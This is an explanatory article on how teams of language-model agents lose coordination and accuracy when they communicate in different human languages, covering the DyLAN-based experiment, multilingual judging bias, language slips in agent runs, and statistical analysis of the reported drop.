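# The Tower of Babel problem: how language differences can disrupt teams of language-model agents

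## What the Tower of Babel problem is

The Tower of Babel problem is a loss of coordination and task success in a team of AI agents that all run on the same language model but communicate in different human languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) named the problem after the Genesis story in which builders lose their common language and abandon their tower. The comparison is a little too strong, because the builders could not understand each other at all, while copies of one model can read each other's messages more or less well. A mixed-language team therefore keeps working and is often right, but it may do worse than it would in a single language. In the paper's experiment, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 67.5%. It is hard to say whether such a fall is a failure of coordination or only the combined effect of several agents each working in a language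 they handle badly.

### Agents, teams and messages

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over several steps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop." The model reads the task, picks a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer.

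Several agents can run on the same model but have different contexts. An agent's context is the text it has in front of it, which includes its role ("you are the planner"), its share of the task, and the record of its own steps so far. Anthropic, an AI company, documents an example in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. In Claude Code, its programming tool, one session acts as the lead and starts teammates, which run on the lead's model unless the user or the settings choose another. Each teammate begins with the project's general instructions and an opening message from the lead, but without the lead's earlier conversation. The agents then write to each other through mailboxes, which are files that hold messages, and most also share a task list. Two copies of a model can therefore have quite different information, and one copy's findings help another only if the first writes them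 down and the second reads them correctly. Passing a message or partial result from one agent to another is called a handoff.

One reason language-model agents write to each other in prose is convenience, because a model already takes in and produces text, so one model's output can serve as the next one's input. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of the alternatives, adds that people can read the messages to find faults and check what the agents are doing. Text also works between agents from different makers. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains Agent2Agent, a public standard for delegating work from one agent to another without the sender seeing the other agent's memory, model or plan. An Agent2Agent message consists of text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. One of Ghumare's samples is a plain English request for a route to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The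 sample agent description lists "text" as an accepted input but does not specify a language.

But text loses information. While a model composes a message, it holds an internal state of thousands of numbers, which reflects, among other things, the wordings it might have chosen instead. A single token carries at most log₂ V bits, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary; Liu puts this at roughly 15 to 17 bits. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) formalize the argument. Agent A turns its internal state h into a message f(h), and agent B must estimate h from f(h). Many different states yield the same message, so B cannot recover the original exactly, and the errors can add up over a long exchange. This argument is theoretical, and an agent rarely needs all of h to do its job. Some researchers pass internal states directly between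 models, but this requires access to both models' internals and some way of matching them to each other, and people can no longer read what passes between the agents.

Agents misunderstand each other even when they all use English, and any loss caused by language differences comes on top of that. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent gave its helpers a short instruction to look into the semiconductor shortage. One helper researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that writes "set the counter" to another agent, which may then set a different counter, or set the right one to the wrong value, because models tend to invent missing details. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises an analysis of seven popular multi-agent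 frameworks on more than 200 tasks, in which teams often did very little better than a single agent. A fair measure of the Tower of Babel problem therefore compares a mixed-language team with the same team working in one language.

### The definition

Mukherjee and colleagues define the Tower of Babel problem as the loss of coordination and task success that results when "otherwise identical agents" are led, "intentionally or accidentally", to use different languages with each other. "Otherwise identical" means that the agents share the same underlying model. They can still have different roles, since the researchers' own agents included an economist and a doctor. An agent may accidentally drift into the language of a document it has just read, or an attacker may intentionally push it into another language.

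The definition assumes that all the agents run on the same model, which separates the effects of mixed languages from those of mixed models. Anthropic described a research system in which one Claude model ran the lead agent and a smaller one ran the helpers. If the agents in such a team misunderstand each other in English, the difference between their models may be the cause. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which the boundaries of meanings differed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two similar models from one company. When a team mixes both models and languages, an observer cannot tell which of the two caused a failure. Codes that agents invent for themselves are a separate problem, because the agents then share a language that people don't understand.

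Mukherjee and colleagues attribute a model's weaker performance in some languages to incidental multilingualism, meaning ability in many languages that arises as a side effect of training on a huge, uneven body of web text. They contrast it with multilingualism by design, in which developers set explicit goals for each language and choose data and tests to match.

To show how uneven the incidental kind of language support is, researchers asked five models that were at the frontier in spring 2026 to list the languages they supported, using 20 different English wordings of the question. GPT-5.4 named 187 languages in at least one of its lists but only 28 in all of them. Llama 4 Maverick's lists ranged from one language to 183. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had claimed and ran the sentences through a language identifier, which cut GPT-5.4's 187 languages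 to 134. The models also understated their abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that it could write or speak Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, and then correctly translated a sentence from it.

Models' self-reports are poor evidence of their abilities, so results on actual tasks matter more here. Across 203 languages, the models typically attempted more than 94% of requests for stories, conversations, translations and computer code, although they were explicitly allowed to refuse. They were correct much less often. In a team, an agent that lacks skill in a language will therefore usually send the other agents a poor message without warning them.

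The definition leaves open whether a team that does worse at its task has also coordinated worse. A Quechua-writing member who answers badly lowers the team's task success, but does not obviously harm its coordination. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate the two effects. Separating them requires a more detailed account of what can go wrong.

### Four sources of loss

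Suppose a trading company asks a team of three agents, all copies of one model, whether a warehouse near Seville can take 9,000 crates on 1 December. A researcher agent works in Spanish, because the warehouse's papers are in Spanish. A planner works in English, the language of the request. A checker works in Hindi, because the company's office in Delhi will read its notes. The researcher reports to the planner, either of them may propose an answer, and the checker decides which answer goes out. According to the papers, the warehouse has room for 12,500 crates, another tenant's crates take up 2,000 of those places, and the space is free from 3/11, which in Spain means 3 November, so the right answer is yes. This example is invented, but such a mixture of languages is fairly ordinary. Many of the 67 workplace tasks in *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) require an agent to combine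 material in several languages.

The researcher may be worse at its job in Spanish. For example, it might subtract the other tenant's 2,000 crates twice, get 8,500 and report that the shipment will not fit, when in English it would have got 10,500. This is weaker individual work, because the researcher would have made the same mistake without the other two agents.

Errors of this kind can look like failures of the team. Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues (2026), in *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures*, studied planner agents, which turn a user's request into steps for other agents to carry out. They collected tasks that a system had solved in English but failed in another language, and compared the two plans. In 80 failures across six languages, including Igbo, Bengali and Swahili, they found plans that named the wrong person or thing, dropped a date, altered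 a file name, or changed the aim of the task. Some sound plans still led to an answer in the wrong form, such as 116000 for 116. When a plan is faulty, the worker agents may follow it exactly and deliver the wrong result, so a team can coordinate well and still fail because one agent misread the request.

Even if the researcher makes no mistakes, the planner can misread its message. The researcher might write that the space is "libre desde el 3/11" (free from 3 November). The planner, which works in American English, reads the date as 11 March and concludes that the warehouse opens more than three months too late. Each agent is competent in its own language, and the error arises between them. One could check this by giving the same planner the same report in English, with the date in American format. If the planner then answers correctly, the handoff caused the error.

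An agent can also understand everything and still act differently because of the language it works in, which this report calls shifted behaviour. It may be more cautious or more generous, or apply another standard. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in judging. They had eight AI evaluators score every version of a set of questions and answers that human translators had put into 23 languages. Four of the evaluators were ordinary language models told to give marks from 1 to 5. On average, their marks for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew at the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. If the pass mark is 4 and the planner sends over an answer with no calculation behind it, a copy that checks in English might give it 3.8 and send it back, while a copy that checks a Hindi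 version might give it 4.2 and let it through. This matters in a team because the other members rely on the checker to apply the standard they would apply themselves.

Finally, a team can reject a correct answer that one of its members proposed. Suppose the researcher correctly proposes "yes" in Spanish, the planner proposes "no" in English, and the checker picks the English answer. The team has misweighted its members' contributions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most of the judge models it tested clearly favoured an English answer over one in another language, whichever was correct. The judges of Zhou and colleagues gave Hindi generous marks, but they marked one answer at a time, with the question, answer and instructions all in the same language, rather than comparing answers in two languages. A Hindi answer could well earn a high mark by itself and then lose to an English one,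 so the direction of the bias may depend on whether a team uses a pass mark or a direct comparison.

Shifted behaviour and misweighted contributions can overlap. A checker that becomes lenient also causes a weighting problem once its marks are used to decide between colleagues. Weaker individual work is easier to separate from the other three sources of loss, and this distinction matters more because only those three concern interaction. A team can lose many points to weaker individual work without any failure of coordination, and better messages would not recover them.

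A total score cannot separate the four, but well-chosen comparisons can partly do so. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), a study of agents that play a game across a language barrier, first has all the players use the same language, to make sure that they can play competently in each one. The same check would help with the warehouse team. Suppose the team gets 80% of such questions right when everyone works in English, 76% when everyone works in Spanish and 69% when everyone works in Hindi, an average of 75%. If the mixed team also scores about 75%, weaker individual work can account for the whole fall from 80%. If it scores 68%, about 7 points remain unexplained, and interaction is the likely cause. The average is only a rough baseline, since a weak planner may do more harm than a weak checker.

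Most of what follows tries to tell the four apart, using several kinds of evidence. Experiments on mixed-language teams measure the total loss, and tests of when models switch language show how such teams form without anyone planning them. Tests of single agents measure the decline in individual performance. Games show whether a model behaves the same way in different languages, and games with a translator between two groups of players show what happens to messages in translation. Trials of remedies, such as routing handoffs through English in *Translating the Translator* (2026), give indirect evidence. If changing only the messages restores the score, the messages probably caused the loss.

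## The experiment that named the problem

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their idea in May 2026 on a team of seven agents that answered exam questions. They modelled the team on DyLAN (Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network), an earlier system in which agents rate each other's answers and the highest-rated agents stay on the team. Mixed languages can harm such a team both when an agent answers a question and when other agents judge the answer.

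### How DyLAN chooses its agents

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, wanted to find out which agents are useful for a task without having the correct answers. They compare this to a medical consultation, where a doctor whose specialty turns out to be irrelevant leaves the discussion. For multiple-choice questions, they set up seven copies of GPT-3.5 and described a different role to each in a few sentences: mathematician, programmer, lawyer, historian, economist, psychologist and doctor.

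In a trial run, each agent first answers the question alone. Every agent then receives the others' answers in shuffled order, with a warning that they might all be wrong, and updates its own. In the same reply, it scores each answer it has read from 1 to 5, which Mukherjee and colleagues call inter-agent evaluation. Around the third round, a separate copy of the model, the ranker, picks the two best answers, and only the agents that wrote them continue. The discussion ends when more than two thirds of the agents agree, or after four rounds at most, and the most common answer in the last round becomes the team's answer.

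DyLAN then works out how much each agent contributed. It starts from the last round, where the agents that gave the agreed answer share one unit of credit equally, and passes the credit backwards:

I(t−1, i) = Σⱼ I(t, j) × w(t−1, i, j)

Here I(t, j) is the credit of agent j in round t, and w(t−1, i, j) is the share of j's marks that went to agent i's answer in the round before. Suppose two agents end with a credit of 0.5 each, and gave 40% and 20% of their marks to the economist's previous answer. The economist's credit for that previous round is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. An agent's credits over all rounds add up to its Agent Importance Score, and the four agents with the highest scores form the team for that subject. Those four then answer the questions through the same kind of discussion.

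The procedure uses no answer key, so the agents' final agreement serves as a substitute for the truth. An agent with little credit also has little influence on other agents' credit, so an unfair mark can both lower an agent's credit and reduce the weight of the marks it has given.

In the original, all-English system, the marks generally helped to pick better teams. Liu and colleagues tested the system on a fifth of the test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. GPT-3.5 alone got 66.4% right, all seven agents together got 69.5%, and the selected teams of four got 70.5%. On five subjects examined more closely, selection raised accuracy from 63.5% to 73.6%, while four agents picked at random reached only 64.8%. Some of the choices are hard to explain, though. For example, the doctor had its highest scores in high school computer science.

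### The test of May 2026

Mukherjee and colleagues kept the seven roles and what they saw as the core of DyLAN. Each agent answers, the agents score each other's first answers, and the scores determine which agents join the discussion that follows. The researchers describe their version as simplified and do not specify how many agents join the discussion. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU that human annotators had rechecked for errors.

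When all seven agents worked in English, the team got 75.0% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 67.5% when the researchers "tricked" each agent into using a different, randomly chosen language and changed nothing else. The mixed-language team gave 32.5 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 25, or 30% more.

There are seven roles but nine languages: English, Mandarin Chinese, isiZulu, Greek, Hungarian, Bengali, Quechua, Turkish and Romanian. If no two agents shared a language, each team used only seven of the nine. There are 36 possible sets of seven, of which 21 contain both Quechua and isiZulu and only one contains neither. A mixed-language team could also include one agent that still worked in English. Mukherjee and colleagues do not say whether they drew the languages once or afresh for every question. This matters because a team with both Quechua and isiZulu is probably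 a good deal weaker than one with neither.

The researchers also do not report which model the agents ran on, how many questions the agents answered or how often the test was repeated. The all-English score is not far above the 70.5% that DyLAN scored with GPT-3.5 in 2023. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) gave the much newer GPT-6.1 translated questions from the same family, each with a proposed answer, and it judged about 96% of the answers correctly. Judging an answer is a slightly different task from choosing one, but the gap is large. The May test probably used either a fairly weak model by 2026 standards or an unusually hard set of questions, and a stronger model might lose less accuracy.

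The marks varied with language too. Agents working in Greek gave agents working in Turkish marks about one standard deviation lower than they gave agents working in Western European languages, and the Turkish agents did the same to the Greek ones. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a mark from the average. Agents working in Romanian and Hungarian showed a weaker version of this pattern. Agents working in Quechua and isiZulu got much lower marks from nearly all agents.

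This evidence is anecdotal. Mukherjee and colleagues give no table of marks and don't say how many marks they compared. English is the only Western European language on their list, so it is unclear what baseline they used for the Greek and Turkish agents' marks. In a footnote, they concede that choosing several Balkan languages may have exaggerated the effect, given the region's history. The model may have absorbed old hostilities from its training text, or its answers in Greek and Turkish may simply have been worse than its answers in English. In the second case, every marker would rate both sets of answers lower, and the two agents would seem biased against each other while agreeing with the rest of the team. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the Greek agent's marks for the Turkish answers with the marks another agent, such as the Bengali one, gave the same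 answers.

### How biased marks change the team

A small invented example shows how such marks can affect selection. Seven agents mark each other from 1 to 5, and the four with the highest averages go on to the discussion. Suppose the Greek and Turkish agents each take one point off the other's mark, and five of the six other agents take one point off the Quechua agent's mark.

| Working language | Average mark without bias | Average mark with bias |
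|---|---|---|
| English | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Greek | 3.80 | 3.63 |
| Turkish | 3.70 | 3.53 |
| Quechua | 3.60 | 2.77 |
| Hungarian | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| Bengali | 3.20 | 3.20 |

The English, Greek, Turkish and Quechua agents advance without bias, but the Hungarian agent replaces the Quechua agent when bias is included. The bias between the Greek and Turkish agents would not have changed the result by itself, because each agent receives six marks and one hostile mark lowers its average by only a sixth of a point. The Turkish agent would have kept its place by only 0.03, though. A bias that nearly all agents share does far more damage than a bias between two of them, so the low marks for Quechua and isiZulu probably affected the team more than the more striking Greek and Turkish ones.

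They did not necessarily make the team worse. In the example, the Quechua agent deserved its 3.6, so the team lost a good member. But if its answers had been poor, its colleagues would have been right to mark it down, and leaving it out would have helped. Mukherjee and colleagues write that the effect has nothing to do with whether answers are correct, but they do not compare the marks for correct answers with the marks for wrong ones. They also grant that some of the effect may come from the model's weak command of these languages.

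DyLAN's own results give some idea of how much accuracy a team could lose if its marks were unreliable. Over the whole exam, choosing four agents by their marks raised accuracy by one point, so the original team would have lost about that much if the marks had been pure noise. On the five subjects examined more closely, it would have lost almost nine points, the difference between selection by marks and random selection. The members of a mixed-language team presumably differ more in quality than seven copies working in English, so selection would affect accuracy more, whether for better or worse.

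### Whether model judges mark the same content alike

Researchers have studied language bias in marking much more thoroughly outside teams, by showing a judge model the same content in several languages.

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as judges on five tasks, in 25 languages overall. They treated a model's verdicts in each language as a separate rater's and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the raters agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average was only about 0.3. Agreement was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor a model trained specifically for many languages did reliably better.

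However, a judge can have a low kappa even when its verdicts rarely differ between languages. This can happen when it accepts nearly every answer, and Fu and Liu showed the judges only correct reference answers. On reading-comprehension questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. That kappa implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96.1% of the time, slightly more than the roughly 95.4% expected if it had made its few rejections at random. The judge was inconsistent about which answers it rejected, but it rejected very few. GPT-3.5 accepted only 56.1% of summaries, so its kappa of 0.17 on that task implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched only about 59% of the time.

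Liu, Fan and Fu also tested judges on wrong answers, pairing every question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. In 22 languages, GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, and its kappa over all language versions was 0.95. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, matched its English verdicts 85.7% of the time. Jev, a cheap model that outputs the probability of each verdict instead of writing text, matched 93.4% of the time, but its rate varied widely between languages, with 96.8% in Albanian and 77.5% in Yoruba. So the kind of language bias seen in May could be small in a team that uses a strong current model and considerable in a team that uses a cheap one.

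That holds for yes-or-no verdicts, but DyLAN's agents give marks from 1 to 5, and Fu and Liu found that such grades were usually less consistent across languages. On school mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5's kappa dropped from 0.26 to 0.07 when it had to grade. Grading is also hard for the newest models. When GPT-6.1 rated responses on a five-level scale in 47 language varieties, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings. One study reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reported that models agreed with people less when they marked single answers than when they compared two, and that agreement was particularly low in Bengali, one of the languages of the May test.

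The direction of the bias also varies. Mukherjee and colleagues found that agents in low-resource languages were marked down. But in such languages, Liu, Fan and Fu found that Jev tended to accept wrong answers it had rejected in English, while Qwen tended to reject right answers it had accepted in English. A team running on Jev might therefore accept too many wrong answers from its isiZulu member, while a team running on Qwen might reject too many right ones. Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured leniency towards Hindi, which is also evidence against a general rule that smaller languages get lower marks.

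Studies in which models compare two answers also give mixed results. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had four models choose the better answer in 419 pairs for which it was already known, working in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of the choices differed from those made in English, and all four judges were most accurate in English. Yin then paired the better English answer with its own Chinese translation. The judges called most of these pairs ties, but in the rest they picked Chinese more often than English. The judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* mostly favoured English instead. They had to choose between a right answer in one language and a wrong answer in another, so perhaps a preference for English appears mainly when a judge is unsure but has to choose.

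*Fairness or Fluency?* also examines whether familiarity explains the judges' language preferences. It measures familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. Judges preferred the more predictable answer, but only weakly (a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4), and an answer's language still made a difference when perplexity was equal. When the question was not in English, the judge M-Prometheus-14B nearly always leaned towards the answer in the question's language, while Aya-Expanse-32B nearly always stayed with English.

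These studies make it quite plausible that language affected the marks in the May team. They do not confirm the particular patterns, because none of the experiments had a judge working in Greek mark an answer in Turkish.

### How a small individual loss becomes a large team loss

The 7.5 points themselves might have nothing to do with marking or with any other interaction. Imagine that seven agents never exchange a word and simply vote, and that each of them is right with probability p, independently of the rest. The majority is right when at least four of them are:

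P = Σ C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7

C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents are right. The majority is right 74.8% of the time when p = 62%, and 67.1% of the time when p = 58%. A four-point drop in each agent's accuracy therefore lowers the team's accuracy by almost eight points, which is about the whole drop that Mukherjee and colleagues report. The agents in this calculation don't coordinate, so the loss can't come from a coordination failure.

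The majority can become less accurate even if only some of the voters do. If five of the voters stay at 62% accuracy and the other two, say the ones working in Quechua and isiZulu, drop to 48%, the majority is right 67.2% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the agents make their mistakes independently, which copies of one model surely do not. In DyLAN's results, seven copies of GPT-3.5 got 69.5% even after talking to each other, whereas seven independent voters with GPT-3.5's individual accuracy of 66.4% would reach about 82%. When agents share most of their mistakes, voting improves accuracy less, but it also magnifies individual losses less. If all the agents always agreed, the team's accuracy would equal each member's, so every member would have to lose the full 7.5 points. Two weak members could not then explain the drop, because the other five would outvote them every time. The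 average individual loss needed to explain the result is therefore probably between 4 and 7.5 points, and the more alike the agents' mistakes are, the more widely that loss has to be spread over the team.

Losses of this size seem plausible for a fairly weak model working in these languages, though tests of single agents would have to confirm that. Some evidence also suggests that mixing languages can make a vote less accurate even without any conversation. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) had a model judge the same item in several languages and took the majority verdict. On two of the benchmarks, this did substantially worse than asking the model once. Repeated votes within one language made little difference either way.

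None of this shows that the May team had no coordination problems. Misread messages and biased selection could have lowered its score by several points, but we can't tell from the total score whether they did.

### How much of the drop could be chance

Any test on a limited number of questions has a sampling error. If the two teams' results are treated as independent samples of n questions each, the standard error of the difference between them is

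SE = √(0.750 × 0.250 / n + 0.675 × 0.325 / n)

| Number of questions | Standard error (points) | 95% range for the drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.1 | −12.3 to 27.3 |
| 200 | 4.5 | −1.3 to 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 to 11.5 |
| 3,000 | 1.2 | 5.2 to 9.8 |

With 1,000 questions, the drop from 75.0% to 67.5% would be well beyond what chance produces. With 200, it would be suggestive, but the range of plausible true differences would still include zero. The number of questions can't be worked out from the percentages, because 30 and 27 right answers out of 40 give exactly the same figures as 750 and 675 out of 1,000.

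If both teams answered the same questions, as they presumably did, the table somewhat overstates the uncertainty. Only the questions that one team got right and the other got wrong then carry information about the difference between them. For example, if 20 of 200 questions were answered correctly only by the English team and 5 only by the mixed-language team, the drop would again be 7.5 points, but its standard error would be 2.4 points instead of 4.5. Others could do this calculation if Mukherjee and colleagues published the results for each question.

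Asking more questions cannot remove every source of variation. Language models often answer differently when run again, and a different draw of languages would have produced a different team. If the researchers drew the languages only once, then even with 3,000 questions the result would be precise for that one assignment of languages to roles but would show little about mixed-language teams in general.

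### The missing control conditions

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the drop solely to changes in the agents' behavior caused by language. Language was the only thing they changed, so this explanation holds unless the drop was due to chance. But the experiment doesn't show whether the agents understood their questions less well, answered less well, misread each other or chose the wrong teammates.

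The easiest way to narrow this down would be to look at the agents' first answers. Each agent gives its first answer before reading anything from the others, so these answers show how good each one is in its working language. A majority vote on them shows what the team could do without communicating. *Debate or Vote* (2025) isolates the effect of communication in debates between agents by comparing a vote on the initial answers with the result after several rounds of discussion. If a vote on the first answers scored 68% for the mixed-language team and 75% for the English team, nearly all of the loss would have been present before the agents communicated. If both votes scored 75% and only the mixed-language team fell to 67.5% afterwards, the interaction would have caused the loss. If the researchers kept the first answers, they could check this without running any new questions.

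The experiment also lacks teams that work entirely in Greek, entirely in Quechua and so on. Their average score would serve as a baseline, as in the warehouse example.

One could test the marking by translating every first answer into English before the agents mark it. If the Turkish agent's marks went up although the content had stayed the same, the other agents had been reacting to the language. The translation would have to preserve every error, as Yin explicitly instructed the translating model to do, because correcting a weak answer changes what the judges are supposed to assess. One could also test whether biased marks make the mixed-language team less accurate by letting it choose its members at random, as Liu and colleagues did with theirs, and checking whether it does better than when it chooses them by marks.

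Finally, the experiment needs many different draws of languages, including some without Quechua and isiZulu. A team working in English, Mandarin, Greek, Hungarian, Turkish, Romanian and Bengali would mix just as many languages. If it scored close to 75%, most of the reported drop would come from the model's poor handling of Quechua and isiZulu rather than from mixing languages.

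## How agents come to use different languages

In the May experiment, the researchers chose the languages and made sure the agents used them. Outside an experiment, a team can end up with the same mixture either because someone wants it to or without anyone planning it.

When a designer intends an agent to use a particular language, the most common reason is that its users speak it. An agent that answers Turkish customers should write in Turkish, and *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) cites earlier research in which bilingual people preferred chatbots that followed their choice of language. If that agent also writes to the other agents in Turkish, the team ends up with a mix of languages that its designer may never have considered. Designers can also assign different languages to agents within a team, for instance to match the documents each one has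 to read, as in the warehouse example. Adversaries, too, can plant text that nudges an agent into another language.

Agents can also switch languages by accident. Mukherjee and colleagues mention multilingual web pages and leftovers of translation as possible triggers, but a model can also switch without having read a foreign-language document. An accidental switch may go unnoticed until the result is wrong, whereas someone who assigned the languages knows where they change and can plan for it.

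### Foreign and half-translated text

An agent that works in a language other than English usually still reads some English. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated 699 agent tasks into 23 languages, including the instructions, the databases and the simulated users' lines. They had to leave the names of tools and data fields in English because translating them would have broken the software. An agent in the Hindi version therefore reads Hindi instructions next to English tool names. Real workplaces are presumably messier, with half-translated product lists and web pages that have German menus around English articles.

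Which language a model leans towards in such a mixture depends partly on the grammar. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, gave ten models 955 factual questions in English, in translation and in mixtures of English with one of nine other languages. "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" keeps English grammar and puts only the title, *Pride and Prejudice*, into Korean. The opposite version has Korean grammar and an English title. The researchers then compared the model's internal state for each mixed question with its states for the two unmixed versions:

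anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the foreign version

The average was +0.25 when English supplied the grammar and −0.32 when the other language did. The answers got worse along the same path. On a scale where 100 means that the answer's words match the reference answer exactly, the models averaged 14.8 on English questions, 11.3 on mixed questions with English grammar, 8.7 on mixed questions with foreign grammar and 6.7 on fully foreign ones. (The scores are so low because the questions ask for obscure facts.)

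A Spanish report with a few English product names in it would thus probably shift a model's internal states towards Spanish. The model might then write in Spanish too, but that is a guess, since Park and colleagues measured internal states and the quality of answers but not the language of the answers. Their scores suggest that mixing languages did little harm in itself. On average, scores on the mixed questions fell between those on the English and the fully foreign ones, although three of the ten models did slightly worse on mixed questions with foreign grammar than on fully foreign ones.

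### Slips into the wrong language

Researchers use the term "language confusion" for a model's failure to answer in the language the user asked for or would expect. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues published a test for it, the Language Confusion Benchmark. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of the results, Llama and Mistral models of that time often answered in the wrong language, especially when a task involved more than one language.

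GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, answered in the right language 96% to 98% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues apply a 2% error rate to two billion ChatGPT queries a day and estimate that more than 40 million answers daily are in the wrong language. This estimate is probably too high because it treats everyday queries like the prompts of a benchmark that deliberately covers many languages. A large share of real queries are in English, where models rarely answer in the wrong language.

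In newer tests of ordinary conversation, models keep to the expected language more reliably. When Kim and colleagues kept a whole conversation in German, Chinese, Spanish or Arabic, each of the five models they tested answered in that language at least 98.4% of the time. In all-English conversations, none of them ever switched to another language. In spring 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues had five newer models write longer texts in 141 languages. All five kept almost perfectly to the requested language when it had plenty of digital text, and they differed clearly from each other only in the languages with the least digital text.

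Agents use the wrong language more often than these figures suggest. In BabelArena, five models from 2026 carried out tasks with many steps, and another model then read everything the agent had written for the user. A run failed if it contained even one passage in the wrong language, even if the agent later switched back.

| Tasks in BabelArena | Runs entirely in the right language (lowest to highest of five models) |
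|---|---|
| Food delivery, in-store purchases and travel services (VitaBench) | 94.7% to 99.9% |
| Varied office and service tasks (Claweval) | 88.7% to 98.8% |
| Customer service under company rules (τ³-Bench) | 82.5% to 95.0% |
| Long travel and shopping plans (DeepPlanning) | 57.5% to 90.0% |

Every model slipped into the wrong language more often in low-resource languages, but the size of the difference varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept to the right language in 98.6% of runs in high-resource languages and 83.8% in low-resource ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 90.4% and 86.7%.

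Kuang and colleagues also found that 91.2% of the language switches in 2,000 faulty runs from DeepPlanning and Claweval were into English. Many were short remarks before the agent used a tool, such as "Let me check the weather now", or an English sentence before a travel plan that was otherwise in the right language. The researchers suspect that the switches come from training data. The English tool names may also contribute, though no one has tested that.

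Most of these remarks probably don't affect the task. A weather tool returns the same forecast whatever the agent wrote before calling it. But using the wrong language inside a tool call can matter. Among 1,600 failed VitaBench runs, Kuang and colleagues attributed 3% to 5% of each model's failures to language, mainly because an agent misused a tool, for example by filling in its fields in the wrong language.

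Slips are mainly a danger to teams that are supposed to share a working language other than English, because agents usually slip into English. If one member of a team working in Hindi does this, the team becomes a mixed-language team. An English-speaking team runs much less risk of becoming mixed. In a team that is already mixed, a slip into English may even bring one agent's language closer to that of the others.

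### How slips add up

Even a low slip rate adds up over a long run. If each message has a probability s of being in the wrong language, and slips are independent of one another, the probability of at least one slip in n messages is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

At GPT-4o's rate of 2% to 4% per message, a run of 50 messages has about a 64% to 87% chance of containing at least one slip. A team of seven agents that each write one message per round reaches 50 messages in just over seven rounds.

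The slips are unlikely to be independent, though. The first one stays in the agent's context and may make its next message more likely to be in the same language. If the same 2% to 4% of messages are in the wrong language, but the slips come in bunches of five on average, only about a fifth to a third of 50-message runs contain any slip, and those that do usually contain several. This could be worse for a team, because its members can easily ignore one odd sentence but may have to deal with five messages in a row in a language they read less well.

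How often a model slips into the wrong language also depends on the task. Qwen 3.7 Max kept to the right language in 98.6% of its runs on VitaBench's delivery tasks and in 57.5% of its runs on DeepPlanning's planning tasks. If every run had contained 20 passages for the user, and slips were independent, these shares would correspond to slip rates of about 0.07% and 2.7% per passage, a difference of almost forty times. To know how often a team will slip, a developer therefore has to measure the rate on that team's own tasks. Training and changes to how a model's words are selected can lower the rate.

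If an agent slips into another language for one message, the team may still go on using a single language. The outcome depends on how the other agents respond and whether the first agent switches back.

### Switches in the middle of a conversation

Kim and colleagues tested a similar situation in March 2026, in which a model talks with a person instead of another agent. They took 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns from an existing benchmark. In 113 of them, the model has to recall something the user mentioned earlier. In the other 69, it has to keep following an instruction from the first turn, such as using at most four words per theory. The researchers translated the conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and combined the versions so that the language changed at the user's last question. For example, a conversation in English might end with a question in Spanish,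 or the reverse.

| Model | Followed a switch from English | Followed a switch back to English | Correct, no switch (all foreign) | Correct, switch back to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% | 58.7% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% | 40.3% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% | 11.3% | 11.4% |

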